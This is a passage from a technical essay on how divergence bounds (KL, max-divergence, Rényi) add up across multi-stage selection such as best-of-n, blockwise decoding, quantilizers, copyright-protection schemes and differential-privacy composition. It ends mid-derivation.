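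The rule fails once a later stage can reject earlier choices. Suppose the soft filter acts on the first draw, nothing acts on the second, and a final check keeps only pairs that begin with d. The check passes 30 percent of the pairs it receives, so its KL divergence is 1.20 nats, and adding the soft filter's divergence gives 1.39. But every surviving pair begins with d, which happens one time in ten under the base, so the true total is 2.30. If a pipeline writes a draft sentence by sentence and then discards bad drafts, the chain rule applies only to the writing, and the final check has to be handled with the bounds for repeated filtering.

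### Enforcing a budget one token at a time

Developers can use the chain rule to design a process as well as to measure one. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses it to limit how much copyrighted text a language model reproduces. The method pairs a strong model, whose training data may include copyrighted books, with a weaker "safe" model, which is trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text and serves as the base. For each token, the method finds the distribution closest to the strong model's whose KL divergence from the safe model's stays within a cap. This distribution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities.

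If the cap is k nats after every history, the divergence over T tokens is at most kT. Optimising over whole sequences would require searching exponentially many texts. The full method carries unused budget forward to later tokens. In tests by He and colleagues, it closed up to 75 percent of the measurable gap in copying between the strong model and the safe one.

The KL guarantee may protect against verbatim copying less than it appears to, because such copying is a rare event under the safe model. A cap of 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens gives a budget of 20 nats. A passage with probability e^(−100) under the safe model could appear in about a fifth of outputs without exceeding that budget. He et al. show that their guarantee also holds with max-divergence in place of KL. The same 20 nats would then limit the passage's probability to at most e^(−80).

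Researchers also use the chain rule to measure approximation errors. Masked diffusion models write text by filling in several blanks at once, which ignores some of the dependence between them. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) and *End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing* (2026) both split the resulting divergence exactly into a sum over blocks of text. Both put the target distribution first in the divergence and the approximation second, so the average is over histories drawn from the target.

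### Blockwise best-of-n

Blockwise best-of-n applies best-of-n to each block of B tokens in turn, continuing from the block it keeps. Theorem B.1 of Beirami and colleagues bounds the KL divergence of the finished text from the base:

D(Q‖P) ≤ E_Q[⌈L/B⌉] · (log n − (n − 1)/n).

Here L is the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈L/B⌉ is the number of blocks, rounded up. The proof removes one block at a time. For any preceding text, the first block is an ordinary best-of-n choice and adds at most log n − (n − 1)/n to the KL divergence. If the text ends inside that block, nothing more is added. Otherwise, the rest of the text comes from the same procedure with a longer prompt, and the argument repeats.

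The theorem places no condition on the scores, so the scoring rule may change from block to block. The average number of blocks is taken over the selected outputs. If base answers average 5 blocks and a scorer that favours long answers raises the average to 15, the bound must use 15.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) reports the bound for a decoder that balances several objectives. In one test, the decoder balanced helpfulness and harmlessness, giving more weight to whichever was doing worse. The base model was Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and responses were at most 256 tokens long. The table gives the bounds in nats and the average reward on the worse objective.

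| Candidates per block | KL bound, 16-token blocks | Reward | KL bound, 256-token blocks | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.87 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 9.43 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 18.11 | 1.13 | 1.94 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 27.73 | 1.27 | 3.02 | 0.80 |

Dividing the 16-token bounds by the KL bound for a single best-of-n choice gives about 15 blocks per response in every row, as expected from the length limit. With 256-token blocks, one block should cover the whole response, yet each bound is about 1.6 times the bound for a single choice. Perhaps an end marker pushed many full-length responses just past the limit.

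Choosing among four candidates for each 16-token block gave a higher reward than choosing among sixteen whole responses (0.95 versus 0.80), though its KL bound is about three times as high. Son and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the decoder with 16 candidates and 16-token blocks. Using samples, they estimated that model's divergence at 8.5 nats, far below the decoder's bound of 27.7. Imperfect imitation probably explains part of the difference, since the trained model's reward was also lower than the decoder's, at 1.00. The bound may also be loose.

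The formula probably overstates the KL divergence wherever the next block is nearly certain, and the gap grows as blocks shrink. For a single-token block with two options, at probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, best-of-4 gives a KL divergence of 0.10 nats if the scorer rates the common token higher and 0.22 if it rates the rare one higher, while the formula gives 0.64.

Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *CoDe*, carry the method over to diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in T small steps. After every B steps, their procedure keeps the most promising of N partly cleaned images. Its KL divergence from the base is at most

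(log N − (N − 1)/N) · T/B.

With B = T this is ordinary best-of-N, and with B = 1 selection happens at every step. One test rewarded images that compress to small files, using 500 steps and rewards scaled so that the base model scored 1. Choosing among 100 finished images gave a reward of 1.23, with a KL bound of 3.6 nats. Choosing among 40 candidates after every 5 steps gave 1.65, with a bound of 271 nats. Choosing among 40 after every step gave 1.83, with a bound of 1,357 nats.

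A variant of the procedure starts from a partly noised reference image and runs only a fraction η of the steps, and Singh and colleagues multiply the bound by η. This scaled bound accounts only for the selections. If the base starts from pure noise instead of the same reference image, the chain rule adds a term for the difference between the two starting points.

### Fifteen blocks under two certificates

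A response made of 15 best-of-4 blocks is about as long as those Son and colleagues tested. Its KL bound is 15 × 0.636, or 9.5 nats. Best-of-4 makes each block at most 4 times as likely, so the whole text becomes at most 4¹⁵, or about 10⁹, times as likely. This gives a max-divergence bound of 20.8 nats.

If a failure has a base probability of 10⁻¹², the KL bound alone allows it in up to 37 percent of responses, while the max-divergence bound limits it to about 0.1 percent. As with a single best-of-10, the max-divergence bound gives the tighter limit even though it is larger in nats.

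The actual failure probability under best-of-4 may be well below both limits. If the failure lies entirely within one block, its probability rises to at most 4 × 10⁻¹². If the failure needs a particular outcome in all 15 blocks, each with a base probability of about 0.16, and the scorer always ranks that outcome first, the probability rises to about 3 in 100,000, or about 30 million times the base rate.

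With enough blocks, the KL bound becomes tighter than the max-divergence bound. At 20 blocks, the max-divergence factor is 4²⁰, more than 10¹², so that bound no longer excludes anything. The KL bound still limits the failure to 49 percent, though this is a weak guarantee.

### Selecting at every step or only once

A quantilizer that picks from the top share q of actions at each of T steps makes any history at most q^(−T) times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The quantilizer can instead select once among policies, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do after any history. The base is then a distribution over policies, and the quantilizer picks from the top share q by expected score.

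This keeps the factor at 1/q however many steps follow. No policy becomes more than 1/q times as likely, and the environment responds to a given policy just as it did before. The probability of a history is an average of its probabilities under the different policies, so it can grow by at most a factor of 1/q. With q = 0.1 and six steps, the factor is 10 instead of a million.

Selecting once gives up some score but makes better use of any given cap. Suppose the score is the sum of six independent contributions, one per step, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 under the base. For simplicity, let each policy be a fixed plan of six actions.

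| Selection rule | Average gain in score | Largest factor for any history |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% at every step | 10.5 | 1,000,000 |
| Top 10% of whole plans | 4.3 | 10 |
| Top 68% at every step | 3.1 | 10 |
| Top 1 in 44,000 whole plans | 10.5 | 44,000 |

With the factor capped at 10, choosing among whole plans gains 4.3 and choosing at every step gains 3.1. To gain 10.5, whole-plan selection needs a factor of 44,000, while stepwise selection needs a factor of a million. But whole-plan selection requires far more sampling, because finding a one-in-44,000 plan takes about 44,000 complete plans drawn from the base, while picking from the top tenth at each of six steps takes about 60 single actions. Blockwise best-of-n is attractive because it also reduces sampling.

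The factor q^(−T) matters for harms that depend on a combination of steps. If the total harm is a sum of non-negative harms, one from each step, and no step influences another, selecting the top 10 percent at every step multiplies the expected total by at most 10.

Most decision problems lie between these cases, because each action changes the state in which the next one is taken. A Markov decision process models this with a set of states, where the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. Suppose the unknown harm is a non-negative penalty attached to states, with an expected discounted total of at most 1 under the base policy. The largest possible expected total under a new policy then equals the largest factor by which that policy raises the discounted frequency of any state. This factor is the exponential of the max-divergence between the two policies' discounted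 distributions over states, rather than over histories.

One can therefore look for the policy that maximises expected reward minus a multiple of this factor. This policy cannot be described simply as a "top share", because no policy can produce an arbitrary mix of states, and it may need to choose some actions at random. Linear programming still finds the best guaranteed value in polynomial time. If the base policy depends only on the current state, that value also converges to a finite limit as the discounting weakens, so a long horizon does not erode the guarantee as it does with q^(−T).

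### When only the final output matters

State frequencies summarize the full history, and summarizing can lower a divergence but never raise it. This is the data processing inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës prove for Rényi divergences.

Suppose each best-of-n record contains all n drafts and the chosen draft's position, and the base chooses that position at random. Best-of-n is then a hard filter on these records with a pass share of 1/n, so its KL divergence is exactly log n. If there are no ties, keeping only the chosen draft lowers this to log n − (n − 1)/n. For 15 blocks of best-of-4, the KL divergence is 20.8 nats for the complete record and at most 9.5 nats for the text alone.

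Altschuler and Chewi describe a case with a much larger gap. A base process takes N steps, each adding random noise with variance 1. A second process adds a further random amount at each step, with mean w and variance σ². The divergence between whole paths is of order N(w² + σ²), but the divergence between end points is only of order Nw² + σ². With N = 100, w = 0.1 and σ = 1, the divergence is 15.8 nats for the paths and 0.65 for the end points. The extra noise counts only once at the end because it doubles the total variance, whether there is one step or a hundred, while the shift in the mean accumulates in full. Selection that favours the same direction at every step resembles this shift, so we can't assume that divergence will average out over a long pipeline.

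In blockwise text generation, every chosen block remains in the final output, so that output omits only the rejected drafts. A diffusion model's final output omits much more, because the noisy intermediate images are discarded. The bound of 271 nats applies to the whole path from noise to image, and the divergence between the distributions of finished images may be far smaller. Singh and colleagues found their bounds loose in a two-dimensional test problem, particularly when selection at every step drove the outputs almost to a single point. For an agent that acts along the way, comparing only final outputs is usually not enough. An email sent at step three has its effect whether or not the final report mentions it, so the divergence should be measured over whole histories.

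## What goes wrong when later stages depend on earlier outcomes?

In most real pipelines, later filters depend on what earlier ones produced. A writer who has chosen a gloomy opening may look for a funny second sentence, and an agent that has just failed at a task may search harder for its next action. The per-stage bounds still add up to a valid bound on the total divergence if each one holds after every possible history. If they hold only on average, their sum can be far below the true total.

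### Caps that hold for every history

A pipeline is partly adaptive if each filter may depend on the history but its designers fix the cap on its cost in advance. Suppose the filter at step t, whatever it is, makes no continuation more than e^(ε_t) times as likely as the base would after the same history. Multiplying over the steps gives

Q(x₁, …, x_T) = Π_t Q(x_t | x_<t) ≤ Π_t e^(ε_t) · P(x_t | x_<t) = e^(ε₁ + … + ε_T) · P(x₁, …, x_T).

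The max-divergence of the whole pipeline is therefore at most the sum of the caps. The inequality holds for each factor separately, so the bound doesn't depend on how anyone chose the filters.

KL caps add too, because the chain rule only averages each stage's cost over the selected histories, and an average can't exceed the cap.

For Rényi divergences of a fixed order α, Mironov proves the result for two stages, and repeating the argument covers any number. For α above 1, the formula for two stages can be written as

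e^((α−1)·D_α(Q‖P)) = Σ_x₁ Q(x₁)^α P(x₁)^(1−α) · [ Σ_x₂ Q(x₂|x₁)^α P(x₂|x₁)^(1−α) ].

The bracket is at most e^((α−1)ε₂) for every x₁, and the rest of the sum is at most e^((α−1)ε₁), so the total divergence is at most ε₁ + ε₂. The caps must all have the same order to be added this way. Because the divergence never decreases as the order increases, a cap at order 10 also holds at order 2 and can be added to another stage's cap at order 2.

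Mironov's theorem is about differential privacy, which limits how much one record in a dataset can change the distribution of a computation's output. Privacy requires a cap on divergence in both directions, so that adding a record and removing it both have a small effect. A hard filter can't meet that requirement because it makes some base outputs impossible. But the proof uses the cap in only one direction and doesn't depend on where the two distributions come from, so the theorem applies to selection unchanged.

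### Caps that hold only on average

A divergence bound that holds for every history is hard to establish by testing, because nobody can try every history. A more practical test is to run the base process many times, compute each filter's divergence at each stage, and average the results. But this average is taken over the histories the base process produces, and earlier filtering changes which histories occur.

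Let H be the history that reaches a stage, and c(H) the KL cost of the stage after that history. The stage adds E_Q[c(H)] to the total, but the test measures E_P[c(H)]. If the earlier stages together have a max-divergence of at most ε, then no history is more than e^ε times as likely under Q as under P. Since costs are never negative,

E_Q[c(H)] = Σ_h Q(h)·c(h) ≤ e^ε · Σ_h P(h)·c(h) = e^ε · E_P[c(H)].

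Earlier selection can multiply the divergence a later stage adds. The quantilizer guarantee applies here too, with that divergence in place of the hidden harm.

Suppose 1 percent of base openings are in verse. After a verse opening, stage two keeps only one continuation in 22,000, which adds 10 nats of divergence. After any other opening it does nothing, so its average divergence over base histories is 0.1 nats. Stage one keeps only the verse openings, which adds log 100, or 4.6 nats. Every opening that survives stage one is in verse, so stage two always adds 10 nats and the true total is 14.6 nats. Using stage two's base average instead would give a total of only 4.7 nats. The multiplier is 100, and 100 × 0.1 equals the 10 nats that stage two actually adds, so the inequality can't be improved.

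The gap is larger than it may look in nats. A hard filter with a divergence of 4.7 nats passes about one in 110 base outputs, while this pipeline passes one in 2.2 million.

If stage one had instead kept 1 percent of openings by some feature unrelated to verse, the survivors would still be 1 percent verse, and 4.7 nats would be correct. In general, let c(H) be the number of nats that later stages add after history H. The error E_Q[c(H)] − E_P[c(H)] is the covariance, under the base distribution P, between c(H) and the ratio Q/P. The sum is too low when earlier stages favour histories with large c(H). This may well be common in practice, for instance when both stages use the same scoring program.

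Testing can also miss the histories where stage two adds the most divergence. If only one opening in a million is in verse, 10,000 test runs of the base will probably contain none, and the estimated divergence from stage two will be zero. But if the first stage selects verse, stage two adds 10 nats in every run.

In a longer pipeline the multipliers compound. If each of ten stages at most doubles the probability of any outcome, the multiplier before the tenth stage is 2⁹, or 512. With a base average of 0.001 nats at every stage, the naive sum is 0.01 nats, but the bound is 0.001 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512), or about 1.02 nats.

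A cap on the average divergence does not bound the total max-divergence, which depends on the single worst history. An average of 0.1 nats is compatible with a divergence of 100,000 nats on one history in a million. The cap does limit how common large divergences are. If the average over base histories is 0.1 nats, at most 1 percent of them can have a divergence of 10 nats or more. Among histories produced by earlier stages with a max-divergence of log 5, the limit is 5 percent.

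### When only the KL divergence of the earlier stages is known

The multiplier e^ε needs a max-divergence bound on the earlier stages. If they have only a KL bound D, the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives, for any λ above zero,

E_Q[c(H)] ≤ (D + log E_P[e^(λ·c(H))]) / λ.

This requires the base average of e^(λc) rather than of c, and a few very expensive histories can dominate it. If a is the base average of c and no history costs more than C, then

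E_P[e^(λ·c(H))] ≤ 1 + (a/C) · (e^(λC) − 1),

because the exponential function is convex.

In the verse example, a = 0.1 and C = 10. If the earlier stages have a KL divergence of 1 nat, the best choice of λ is about 0.4, and stage two can add at most 3.6 nats to the total divergence. A first stage that raises the share of verse openings from 1 percent to 36 percent reaches this bound. If the 1 nat were instead a bound on max-divergence, stage two could add at most e × 0.1, or 0.27 nats.

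Without the ceiling C, a bound on stage one's KL divergence and an average divergence for stage two don't limit stage two's expected divergence after stage one is applied. In the earlier example, stage two has a divergence of 100,000 nats on one history in a million. A first stage with a KL divergence of 1 nat can raise the probability of that history to about 9.5 percent, which brings stage two's expected divergence to about 9,500 nats.

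### Errors that compound in imitation learning

A similar problem arises in imitation learning. In behaviour cloning, a learner trains on recorded H-step episodes of an expert and tries to predict the expert's action in each state. Its measured error rate is an average over the states the expert visits. But one mistake may take the learner to a state the expert never visits, where the measured error rate doesn't apply.

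In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) give the standard bound for an episode of H steps with a total reward between 0 and R. If the learner chooses wrongly in a share L of the expert's states, its expected reward is at most about R·H·L below the expert's. If each step can earn up to one unit of reward, R equals H and the shortfall can grow as H². They credit Ross and Bagnell (2010) with showing that this bound is tight, even for a decision problem with three states.

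A car on a cliff road shows how the square arises. The car earns one unit of reward for each step on the road and can't return after going over the edge. With L = 0.001 and 100 steps, it goes over in about 10 percent of episodes, and the average loss across all episodes is 4.9 units of reward. With 200 steps, the average loss is 18.8 units, nearly four times as much. If the car could get back on the road immediately after each mistake, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 units.

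The multiplication bound doesn't help here because the expert never drives off the road, which makes the max-divergence between the learner's histories and the expert's infinite. The loss stays finite only because the reward for each step is bounded.

One remedy is to collect data on the states that the learner itself reaches. The DAgger algorithm does this by letting the learner act and asking the expert what it would have done in each state. With n episodes and a finite set Π of candidate policies, the shortfall is then about μ·H·log|Π|/n, where μ is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover from any mistake with little loss, the shortfall grows only in proportion to H. On the cliff road, μ is as large as H, so the shortfall grows with H² again. The equivalent remedy for a filtering pipeline is to measure the divergence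 each stage adds on histories that the earlier stages have selected, and to measure it again whenever an earlier stage changes.

Foster and colleagues show that the square can often be avoided without querying the expert further. They measure error over whole trajectories instead of single steps. If at most a fraction δ of episodes contain any departure from the expert, the learner loses at most R·δ in average reward. The older analysis bounded the error per step by about log|Π|/n and then multiplied by H to cover an episode. Foster and colleagues prove that a learner trained with logarithmic loss loses only about R·log|Π|/n. This loss is the negative log of the probability the learner gave to the expert's action. For R = H = 100 and log|Π|/n = 0.001, the bound on lost reward falls from 10 units to 0.1, ignoring constants.

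This result requires that the candidate policies include the expert's own, that the expert be deterministic, and that the learner use the same parameters at every step. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, the shortfall can again grow as H². The same can happen if the expert is stochastic, unless each mistake loses little reward, a condition similar to DAgger's. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues rescaled the total reward to a fixed range and found that the shortfall did not grow with episode length.

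The trajectory method helps less with rare disasters. Logarithmic loss controls D(P‖Q), the KL divergence with the expert P first. Its chain rule averages over the expert's own histories, which is convenient because those are the ones on record. But a divergence of 0.01 nats in this direction still allows an event's probability to rise from one in a million under P to one in a hundred under Q. That increase may be tolerable when the only concern is a reward with a limited range, but not when the event is a catastrophe.

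### A cap for each prompt

Near access-freeness applies a divergence bound to copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed it as a way to limit how often a generative model copies its training data. For each copyrighted work C in the data, let safe_C be a model trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every such work,

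D( p(· | x) ‖ safe_C(· | x) ) ≤ k,

where D is either the max-divergence or the KL divergence. Vyas and colleagues count k in bits. In nats, the max-divergence version makes a copy of C at most e^k times as likely as it is under the safe model.

The safe model can usually reproduce C only by accident, and the probability of this shrinks exponentially as C gets longer. With a moderate k, the real model is therefore also very unlikely to copy C. The exception is a prompt that contains C and asks the model to print it, in which case both models copy it. Vyas and colleagues consider this acceptable and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor. For the KL version, they also require that the log-ratio rarely strays far from its average, because a KL bound alone only weakly limits the probability of rare events.

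They also show how to build such a model. The developer splits the training data in two so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half, trains a model on each half, and gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. If each model reproduces a different memorised work half the time, and both give all other outputs the same probabilities, the combined model reproduces neither work and its max-divergence from each original model is log 2.

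The guarantee covers only one response. The token-by-token decoder of He and colleagues meets the definition, but it also resets its budget for each new prompt.

### Prompts that are expensive by choice

In the two-model construction, the cap for each prompt is the logarithm of 1/(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two models' responses (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). Vyas and colleagues averaged this cap over prompts from the training text, one token at a time. For language models with 350 million parameters, the average cap under max-divergence was 7 percent of the next token's entropy, and the average divergence under KL was 1.7 percent. They suggested that copying should therefore become exponentially unlikely for long strings if the divergence per token stays close to its average, but acknowledged that this assumption would not strictly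 hold.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that combining two models, each trained on half of the data, can completely fail to prevent copying. His construction uses a training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. When prompted with that description, the model trained on the half containing the work always returns the work, and the other model returns it with a tiny but positive probability. No other output has positive probability under both models, so after rescaling, the combined model always returns the work. Cohen's example of such a prompt is a one-sentence summary of the message of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*, to which the model could respond with the book.

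This works like the verse example. The cap is tiny on most prompts and enormous on a few, and a user who supplies one of those few acts as the first stage. The user doesn't need to know the text of the work or intend to copy it. But Cohen's training method is contrived, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training behaves this way.

### Many prompts

Cohen also proves that a fixed cap for each prompt, however small, gives no guarantee when a user may send many prompts. In the proof, the safe model returns only coin flips. The real model also returns a single bit, but on prompt number j that bit is slightly more likely to match the j-th bit of the training data. With a cap of k nats, it can return the correct bit with probability e^k/2, as long as k is below log 2. The user repeats each prompt many times and takes the majority answer. For k = 0.1, the model returns the correct bit 55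 percent of the time. About 2,100 repetitions per bit, or 2.1 million prompts in all, are then enough to recover a 1,000-bit text with 99 percent confidence. With larger caps, the model can return several correct bits at once. The number of prompts grows only polynomially with the length of the data and with 1/k.

This doesn't contradict the result that caps holding for every history add up. If the user sends N prompts, the max-divergence of the whole conversation from one with the safe model is at most N·k, even if each prompt depends on earlier responses. But 2.1 million prompts at 0.1 nats each allow 210,000 nats, while reproducing any given 1,000-bit text from coin flips takes only 693 nats. The bound is valid but too large to rule out reproducing the text. Capping the divergence for each prompt limits the total only if the number of prompts is also capped.

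How fast the protection weakens depends on what the user does with the responses. Suppose the safe model's chance of copying is at most s on every prompt sent. The chance that at least one of N responses is a copy is then at most N·e^k·s. If the user instead assembles a work from pieces of the N responses, the chance of a copy can be as large as e^(Nk) times the chance that the same procedure would produce one with the safe model. For k = 0.1 and N = 100, N·e^k is about 110 and e^(Nk) is about 22,000.

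Cohen describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that uses whole responses. The attacker repeatedly sends an image model the same prompt and keeps the image most similar to a chosen work, which is best-of-n with similarity as the score. This raised the rate of infringing images from 0.40 to 13.64 percent with the work's original caption as the prompt, and from 8.52 to 77.36 percent with a prompt designed for the attack. Cohen considers this strong evidence against one of the algorithms Vyas and colleagues proposed, but notes that the tested version sets its rejection threshold differently, so the original theorem does not directly apply to it.

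Vyas and colleagues do not directly discuss repeated prompts. Their stated aim is the narrower one of ensuring that no particular output is substantially similar to a copyrighted work, and they regard a few leaked bits as unlikely to infringe. They accept that their model may contain a full description of its training data, and treat recovering that data as a privacy issue rather than a copyright one. Barak (2023), in a blog post also called *Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, likewise describes k as a limit on the bits that can leak from a work into the model's output for a given prompt. On that reading, Cohen's theorem leaves the original guarantee intact but shows that it does not cover what a user can put together from many outputs.

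Cohen's alternative is to bound what the user finally produces, after any number of prompts. The comparison is with the same user working with a model trained without the copyrighted work. Suppose that such a user would copy with probability at most β. If the developer trains the model with differential privacy at level ε, and each copyrighted work has influenced at most one item in the training data, then the user of the real model copies with probability at most

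(e^ε · N + 1) · β,

where N is now the number of copyrighted works to which the data gives access. (A weaker form of differential privacy adds a further small term.)

This guarantee holds under repeated prompts because ε limits the divergence between the trained models. The user's prompts only process a model that the developer has already released, and processing can't increase a divergence. Selecting once among whole policies protects a quantilizer over many steps for much the same reason.

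A user who wants at most a 10 percent chance of copying needs a β of about 3 in a billion when ε = 5 and N = 200,000. Cohen conjectures that a careful user might achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, though even the user can't check this. He considers it hopeless to build a dataset that meets the one-item condition and is large enough to train a foundation model from scratch, but thinks that tens of thousands of items, enough for fine-tuning, may be feasible.

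## Can the total be smaller than the sum of worst cases?

Adding worst cases allows for a run in which every stage raises the probability of its output by the largest possible factor. Such runs may almost never happen. If so, a bound that excludes a small share of runs can be much lower than the sum and still limit the risk of a rare event.

### Setting aside the most extreme histories

For fresh selections, the log-ratio of a whole history is the sum of the log-ratios of its steps. Call this sum L. It is random because the history is random. Suppose that under the selected process Q it exceeds some number t with probability at most δ. Then for every event E,

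Q(E) ≤ e^t · P(E) + δ.

To prove this, we split E into the histories with L ≤ t and those with L > t. Each history in the first part is at most e^t times as likely under Q as under P, so the first part has probability at most e^t · P(E) under Q. The second part has probability at most δ under Q by assumption. Adding the two gives the bound, which for δ = 0 is the familiar max-divergence bound.

Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, also finds that the smallest δ that works for a given t is the average of max(0, 1 − e^(t−L)) under Q. This is lower than the probability that L exceeds t, because histories where L only just exceeds t barely violate the simple bound Q ≤ e^t · P.

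The bound on Q(E) can never fall below δ, so δ must be small compared with the risk one is willing to accept.

### Why many small costs total about ε√k

Most results about such sums come from differential privacy. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for every output, the log-ratio between its probability with one person's record and its probability without that record lies between −ε and ε. A weaker version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, requires only that the inequality above hold with ε in place of t, whichever of the two output distributions is taken as Q.

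The basic composition theorem says that k stages, each ε-differentially private, are together kε-differentially private. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, note that no smaller bound holds without allowing some extra δ. But the outputs that reach this bound can be very rare. In an example of Steinke's, an algorithm publishes k counts, each with random noise added, and one person's record raises every count by one. The log-ratio reaches kε whenever all k noise terms are positive, which happens with probability 2^(−k), or about one run in a million for 20 counts.

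The advanced composition theorem takes advantage of this. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, proved the original version in 2010. In Steinke's slightly tighter form, the total stays below

kε²/2 + ε√(2k log(1/δ))

except with probability δ. For 100 stages with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is 5.8 nats, where the basic theorem gives 10. For 10,000 stages with ε = 0.01 it is again 5.8, while the basic sum rises to 100.

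The first term limits the average of L. Write Z for the log-ratio of one stage. Under Q, the average of e^(−Z) is

Σ Q(x) · P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x) = 1.

If Z were always ε, the average of e^(−Z) would be e^(−ε), which is less than the required 1. So some outputs must have negative log-ratios, and these lower the average of Z. That average is largest when Z takes only the values ε and −ε, with probabilities e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and 1/(1 + e^ε). It then equals ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is at most ε²/2. With ε = 0.1, this is 0.005 nats, a twentieth of the cap. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2023) states the theorem with this exact average and a different ε for each stage.

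The second term covers the random variation around the average. Each Z lies within ε of zero, so its variance is at most ε². Variances of independent stages add, so the standard deviation of L is at most ε√k rather than kε, because positive and negative deviations largely cancel.

A standard deviation alone says too little about one-in-a-million runs, so the proof works with exponentials. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, implies that the average of e^(λZ) is at most e^(λ(λ+1)ε²/2) for every λ above zero. Multiplying over k stages gives

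E_Q[e^(λL)] ≤ e^(kλ(λ+1)ε²/2).

Markov's inequality then bounds the probability that L exceeds t by e^(kλ(λ+1)ε²/2 − λt). Choosing the λ that minimizes this bound and setting the result equal to δ gives the theorem.

The theorem covers partly adaptive pipelines because the stages need not be independent. The bound on the average of e^(λZ) holds after every history, so the factors still multiply when an analyst picks each algorithm based on earlier outputs.

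The advanced bound is smaller than the basic one only when there are enough stages. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that means at least 31.

### The exact answer, and how hard it is to compute

Kairouz and colleagues found the best possible bound when all stages have the same ε. They showed that the worst case is a simple algorithm that holds a secret bit and reports it correctly with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Anyone who has this report can simulate the output of any ε-differentially private algorithm on the two datasets, so no such algorithm can reveal more than the report does. For k stages, L is ε(c − w), where c and w are the numbers of correct and wrong reports. Since c has a binomial distribution, a computer can find the smallest valid t directly. In the example with 100 stages, this t is 4.8 nats.

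*The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (Murtagh and Vadhan, 2015) gives a typical saving of 30 to 40 percent over the original advanced theorem. In this example, the original theorem gives 6.3, so the saving is 24 percent.

They also solved the case of unequal bounds, which is much harder to compute. With equal bounds, L takes only k + 1 different values, but with unequal bounds, each of the 2^k patterns of correct and wrong reports may give its own total. Murtagh and Vadhan proved that computing the exact optimum is #P-complete, meaning as hard as counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula, even if the bounds add up to very little. But they also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the optimum as closely as one likes, so the hardness is rarely an obstacle in practice.

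### Hard filters with a fixed pass rate

These theorems don't apply to selection as they stand, because a filter's cap limits the log-ratio only from above. An output that a hard filter rejects has a log-ratio of minus infinity.

For a hard filter with pass share p, the proof fails at the step that bounds the average. The average of e^(−Z) under Q covers only the surviving outputs, so it equals p instead of 1. No surviving output then has to have a negative log-ratio, and every one has a log-ratio of log(1/p).

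Suppose a process makes 100 fresh selections, each with a hard filter that passes half of the base outputs after any history. L is then 69.3 nats in every run. Take E to be the set of surviving histories, which has probability 2^(−100) under the base and 1 after selection. Any valid t and δ must satisfy

1 ≤ e^(t − 69.3) + δ,

so lowering t by a single nat requires a δ of at least 0.63. There is no saving to be had. The same is true of a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of actions at each of six steps: the factor of a million is the real one for the histories it can still produce.

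Softening the rejection doesn't help if it stays severe. A filter that cuts rejected outputs to a billionth of their former weight has finite log-ratios, but nearly every selected output still has a log-ratio close to log(1/p).

Privacy researchers can usually ignore this case. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls a distribution of log-ratios degenerate if it has only one finite value, and excludes such distributions from one of its main theorems. Its example compares an output that is always 0 with one that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which is exactly a hard filter with a pass share of one half. The paper remarks that nobody uses such mechanisms in practice, which is reasonable for privacy because a single output of 1 would reveal which dataset the algorithm used. In selection, however, every pass-or-fail inspection is such a mechanism.

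Soft filters that change probabilities only slightly do satisfy the two-sided condition. Suppose each step uses best-of-2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes a single draw, and that the history records only the chosen outputs. Each output becomes between 0.9 and 1.1 times as likely, so every log-ratio lies between −0.105 and 0.095. Over 100 steps, the worst cases sum to 9.5 nats. Advanced composition with ε = 0.105 and δ = 10⁻⁶ lowers this bound to 6.1 nats, and the average total is 0.17 nats.

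### Best-of-n

Ordinary best-of-n also has no useful lower bound on its log-ratio, because it makes the lowest-ranked outputs almost impossible. But its log-ratio varies among the outputs it selects, which is enough to make the total smaller than the sum of worst cases.

If there are no ties and no single output has appreciable probability, the rank u of the chosen output has density n·u^(n−1), as before, so the log-ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. The chance that u is at most v is vⁿ, which makes uⁿ uniform between 0 and 1. The negative logarithm of a uniform variable has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Writing X for −log(uⁿ), the log-ratio of the stage is

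log n − ((n − 1)/n) · X.

The log-ratio reaches its worst case, log n, only when X is zero, meaning the winner is the best output the base can produce. On average it is (n − 1)/n lower, which gives the usual KL formula. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses a related reduction, in which the winning score corresponds to the largest of n exponential variables.

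For 100 fresh best-of-2 selections, the total is

L = 100 log 2 − ½(X₁ + X₂ + … + X₁₀₀).

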